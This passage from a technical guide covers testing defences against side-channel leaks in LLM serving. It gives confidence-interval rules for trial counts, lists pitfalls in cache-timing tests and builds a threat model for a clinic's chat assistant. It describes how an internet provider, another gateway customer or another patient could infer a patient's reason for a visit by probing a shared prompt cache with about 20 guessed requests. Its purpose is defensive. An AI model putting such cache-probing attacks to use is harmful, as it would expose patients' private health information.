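4. Decide the number of trials and the method of analysis before collecting the data that count. Otherwise a tester may stop as soon as the result looks good. Sun and Xiao used one run to find faults in their method, fixed the design for a second, and repeated it unchanged in a third.
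5. Report the advantage with a confidence interval, and give the rates of correct and false alarms separately.

The number of trials depends on how small a leak the operator needs to rule out. If the adversary does little better than guessing, the 95% interval extends about h on either side of the measured advantage, where

h ≈ 1.96 · √(0.5 / n)

and n is the number of trials in each world. An h of 0.1 takes 192 trials per world, 0.05 takes about 770, and 0.01 takes over 19,000. Suppose the attacker answers "yes" in 212 of 400 trials with the secret and 188 of 400 without it. The advantage is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06, and the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.13. The defence may be perfect, or it may leak more than the operator can accept. Sun and Xiao mostly used 30 to 80 trials per world in their tests under load, which is plenty to confirm an advantage of 0.98 but far too few to show that a leak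 has gone.

A careful test can still mislead in several ways:

- It times only the reply to the guess. The first row of the previous table shows how much an adversary can learn from other requests even if that reply is perfectly disguised.
- The "uncached" prompts are actually in the cache, so both worlds look alike. Addagada checked the server's own counter, which showed that only 0.7% of the supposedly uncached text had come from the cache.
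- The clock is in the wrong place. Addagada's response times, for example, came from the server's counters, not from a customer's computer.
- The attack would have failed anyway. Without any defence, one of the attacks on Mirage's smallest model recovered nothing, so its failure against Mirage is not evidence of protection. Testers should always run the attack with the defence off first.
- The tester expects cached replies to be faster. When Fahey called Groq directly from a single account, cached prompts took 0.77 seconds on average and uncached ones 0.46, although the token counts confirmed that caching worked.
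- The test covers only a busy server. Sun and Xiao simulated a defence that admits one request every 20 ms. Under realistic traffic, the advantage for a 4,096-token text fell to between 0.69 and 0.84, but on an idle server requests spaced even further apart gave a perfect reading.

### A worked example: a clinic's chat assistant

Suppose a clinic offers a chat assistant on its website. Patients fill in a short form with their name, date of birth and reason for visiting, then ask questions. The clinic's server puts 1,500 tokens of standard instructions before the form and sends everything to a gateway, which forwards it to a model provider using the gateway's own credentials. The assistant handles 2,000 conversations a month, 100 of them about HIV tests.

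An internet provider that carried all these conversations could try to recognise the 100 with a classifier. Nobody has measured how well this would work, so the clinic assumes a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate between 1% and 5%. The classifier would flag 50 conversations correctly and between 19 and 95 wrongly, so 34% to 72% of its alarms would be correct.

The cache also exposes patients to other customers of the gateway and to other patients. Another customer may share the clinic's cache, but would first have to find out the exact wording of the instructions. Another patient would not need the wording, because the clinic's server adds the instructions automatically. Either could try a known person's name and date of birth with each of 20 common reasons for visiting, which takes 20 requests. If they didn't know the date of birth, covering 60 years of possible dates would take more than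 400,000 requests. The attack works only if the form fills at least one complete cache block, so it is more likely to succeed at a provider that uses small blocks.

If the clinic supplies its own provider key, it no longer shares a cache with the gateway's other customers, but its patients still share one with each other. So the clinic also puts a long random value, different for each patient, between the instructions and the form. The server can still reuse the instructions, so another patient could learn only that someone had used the assistant recently. Putting the value before the instructions would hide that too, but going by Addagada's timings, it would add about 80 ms to the first reply of each conversation.

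The gateway's operator and the model provider can read the text, so the clinic must rely on contracts with them or on confidential computing. The completed threat model covers the other adversaries. The clinic should repeat the checks whenever it changes its software, gateway or model.

| | Patient's internet provider | Another customer of the gateway | Another patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | On the path between the patient and the clinic's website | Anywhere, with an ordinary gateway account | Anywhere, using the clinic's chat page |
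| View | Sizes and times of encrypted messages, and usually the clinic's name | Times and cached-token counts of its own replies | Times of its own replies |
| Goal | Learn whether a patient asked about HIV | Learn why a known person contacted the clinic | Learn why a known person contacted the clinic |
| Evidence | Topic recognition on researchers' own traffic | Cache sharing between test accounts on OpenRouter | All patients' prompts use one provider account, but no published test covers this arrangement |
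| Estimated risk | High for a patient already under suspicion. In a search of all patients, 34% to 72% of alarms right | Moderate. 20 requests if the name and birth date are known, but the instructions must be known too | High if the provider uses small cache blocks. 20 requests if the name and birth date are known |
| Defence | Batches of ten tokens, all padded to one size by the clinic's own server | The clinic's own provider key | A random value for each patient, placed before the form |
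| Check | 800 test conversations per world, recorded on the patient's side, with a classifier retrained on padded traffic. Pass if the whole interval for the advantage is below 0.1 | 250 pairs of random prompts from two gateway accounts, checking times and token counts. Repeat with one account to confirm that the test can detect caching | 800 trials per world with two test patients, also timing requests queued behind the guess. Pass if the whole interval for the advantage is below 0.1 |
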